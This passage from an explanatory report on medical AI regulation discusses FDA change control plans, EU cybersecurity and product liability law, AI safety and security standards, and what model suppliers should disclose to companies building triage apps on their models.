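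A margin of ten points would also let a slightly worse version through. The framework compares an update with the version the FDA originally authorised, which helps stop small losses from accumulating. However, the evidence would weaken with each further update the maker tested on the same 300 patients.

Few device makers use predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) studied 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). If both counts were right, only 15 plans would remain for 2023 and 2025 together, so the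 studies probably selected devices or identified plans differently.

Hospitals may also not hear about a change. Of the 43 plans, 74% described how the maker would notify users, and only 30% of those included direct contact. The most common method was to update the label or instructions.

*AEGIS* reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with machine learning by June 2026 and that makers generally lock the models, so they stay the same after authorisation. Locking prevents unexpected changes but not distribution shift, and makers do not have to report a gradual loss of accuracy to the FDA's database.

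A plan suits Fibresolve because its maker controls the model and still has the old version. The triage app's maker doesn't control its model or have the old version. It could propose to accept any later model from the same supplier that passes a fixed test on 5,000 new cases, but it can't describe a model that doesn't exist yet. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that a plan does not allow a maker to replace a model without restriction. The FDA might accept a narrower plan, such as one limited to a named successor.

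The AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider planned and documented in its first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be. A proposed reform would also add change control plans to EU medical device law. Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, welcome this but note that such plans cover only changes a maker can predict.

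### Cybersecurity and liability

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must design these products securely, check third-party components, and fix vulnerabilities during a support period that is normally at least five years. As adopted, the regulation required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents from 11 September 2026, and to meet most other duties from 11 December 2027.

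It excludes products covered by the Medical Device Regulation, so it would not apply to the triage app, though it would apply to an ordinary appointment app from the same company. An online service that a product depends on counts as part of the product only if the product's maker designed the service or took responsibility for its design. A language model that an unrelated company designed and hosts may therefore fall outside the product, even though the app cannot work without it.

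The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, governs who pays when a defective product injures someone. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that day to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product, whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud. The only software it exempts is free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside commercial activity.

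The man would have to prove that the app was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. He could claim for injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that he did not use for work. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

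One wrong rating does not prove a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Nobody can expect a triage app to be right every time, so the court would need to decide what error rate is acceptable, with few published standards to help it. The app maker's safety case might become the best evidence for either side.

If the app was defective, the app maker is liable as its manufacturer. The model supplier can be liable too if the model was a defective component that the app maker built in, and the man can then claim the full amount from either. The supplier has a defence if the fault lay in the app's design, for example if the app cut off the sentence about chest pain. Under the Directive, a maker is also liable for defects that arise from later updates under the maker's control.

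Contracts cannot reduce the man's rights, but they can determine which company ultimately pays. If the supplier's terms exclude liability for wrong answers, the app maker might pay the man and recover nothing. None of the supplier contracts Facchini examined guaranteed that a model would stay the same. An app maker who accepts such terms needs insurance or enough money to cover mistakes it could not see or prevent.

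### What the technical standards require

Standards could help to settle what counts as reasonable care. Four recent documents deal with learned components or the models behind them, but they differ in purpose and force:

| Document | What it covers | Form |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in functions that keep equipment safe | Technical report (2024), no requirements |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Publicly available specification (2024) |
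| NIST SP 800-218A | Secure development of generative AI | Voluntary US guidance (2024) |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Basic security of AI models and systems | European standard, based on a 2025 specification |

ISO/IEC TR 5469 concerns functional safety, or relying on a system to act correctly when a failure would cause harm. It sorts AI into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first, extra methods can fill the gaps for the second, and no known methods are enough for the third. A large language model would be hard to place in the first class. The report also describes using a separate function that contains no AI to keep an AI system safe. In the triage app, a fixed rule could give every patient who mentions chest pain at least a level 2, whatever the model suggests. The report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, turns such advice into requirements.

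ISO/PAS 8800 goes further, but only for cars. It extends existing car safety standards to errors in a model's output, and covers training data, testing, the safety argument and monitoring on the road. Much of this resembles AMLAS. The standard assumes that the carmaker can get information about how the model was developed. A small app maker that rents a language model lacks the buying power that lets a carmaker demand this information from a parts supplier.

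The other two documents are about security. NIST SP 800-218A adds AI practices to an existing US guide to secure software, such as checking training data for tampering and protecting weights from theft. It divides these practices among model producers, companies that build systems with the models, and buyers of those systems. This division fits the triage app well, but following every recommendation would not ensure that the model assesses chest pain correctly.

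ETSI's standard is the most useful on model changes. It requires developers to treat a major update like a new version and repeat their security tests. It also recommends that they help customers evaluate changes, for example through early access and versioned APIs. The app maker needs these measures, but a supplier can claim to follow the standard without providing them.

A harmonised standard is one that the EU has requested and accepted for a particular law. Companies that follow it can presume they comply with the parts of the law it covers. None of these four standards was written to be a harmonised standard for the AI Act's high-risk rules, and Schnurr reports that the standards intended for that purpose are late.

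### How much should a supplier disclose?

Suppliers have good reasons to hold some information back. Weights and source code are valuable, and rivals could exploit detailed performance figures. Attackers could use a list of known vulnerabilities. A supplier with thousands of customers could also spend a great deal of time answering broad questions, while urgent ones wait. Schnurr warns that suppliers who find the duties uncertain or excessive may refuse to serve high-risk products at all, and patients would then lose useful tools. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or contributed to the series in which both of Schnurr's papers appeared.)

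Integrators reply that the law holds them responsible for risks they can't examine. The app maker can test the finished app without seeing the weights, but the results apply only to the model as it was when tested. The tests also can't show whether the supplier already knows of a fault, such as poor performance with patients who describe pain indirectly. Even if another customer has reported that fault, the app maker may not find it until one of its own patients is harmed.

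Schnurr suggests that suppliers share information differently depending on how sensitive it is. A supplier could publish general facts, share test results under a confidentiality agreement, and show the most sensitive material only to a regulator or a trusted outside reviewer. It would report changes and new risks unprompted and answer specific questions on request. The more a model affects a product's risks, the more information the integrator could reasonably ask for. Article 25 gives no clear basis for sending information to a regulator instead of the integrator, so that option would need further guidance.

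Much of what the triage app's maker needs is not very sensitive. A supplier reveals no trade secret by announcing when it will change a model or filter, or by keeping a snapshot available until a replacement has passed its assessment. Known failure modes are more sensitive, but a supplier can describe the symptoms without explaining how to trigger them. Suppliers have much stronger reasons to keep weights, training data and unpatched vulnerabilities secret, and the app maker could do little with the weights or training data anyway.

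The AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office publish voluntary template contract terms, which could include these points, but a small app maker has little power to insist on them. Before building the app, the app maker can compare suppliers and choose one that will put the notice period, the snapshot's lifetime and access to logs in writing. If none will, it can run an open model on its own servers, where nobody else can change it, or leave triage to the nurse.
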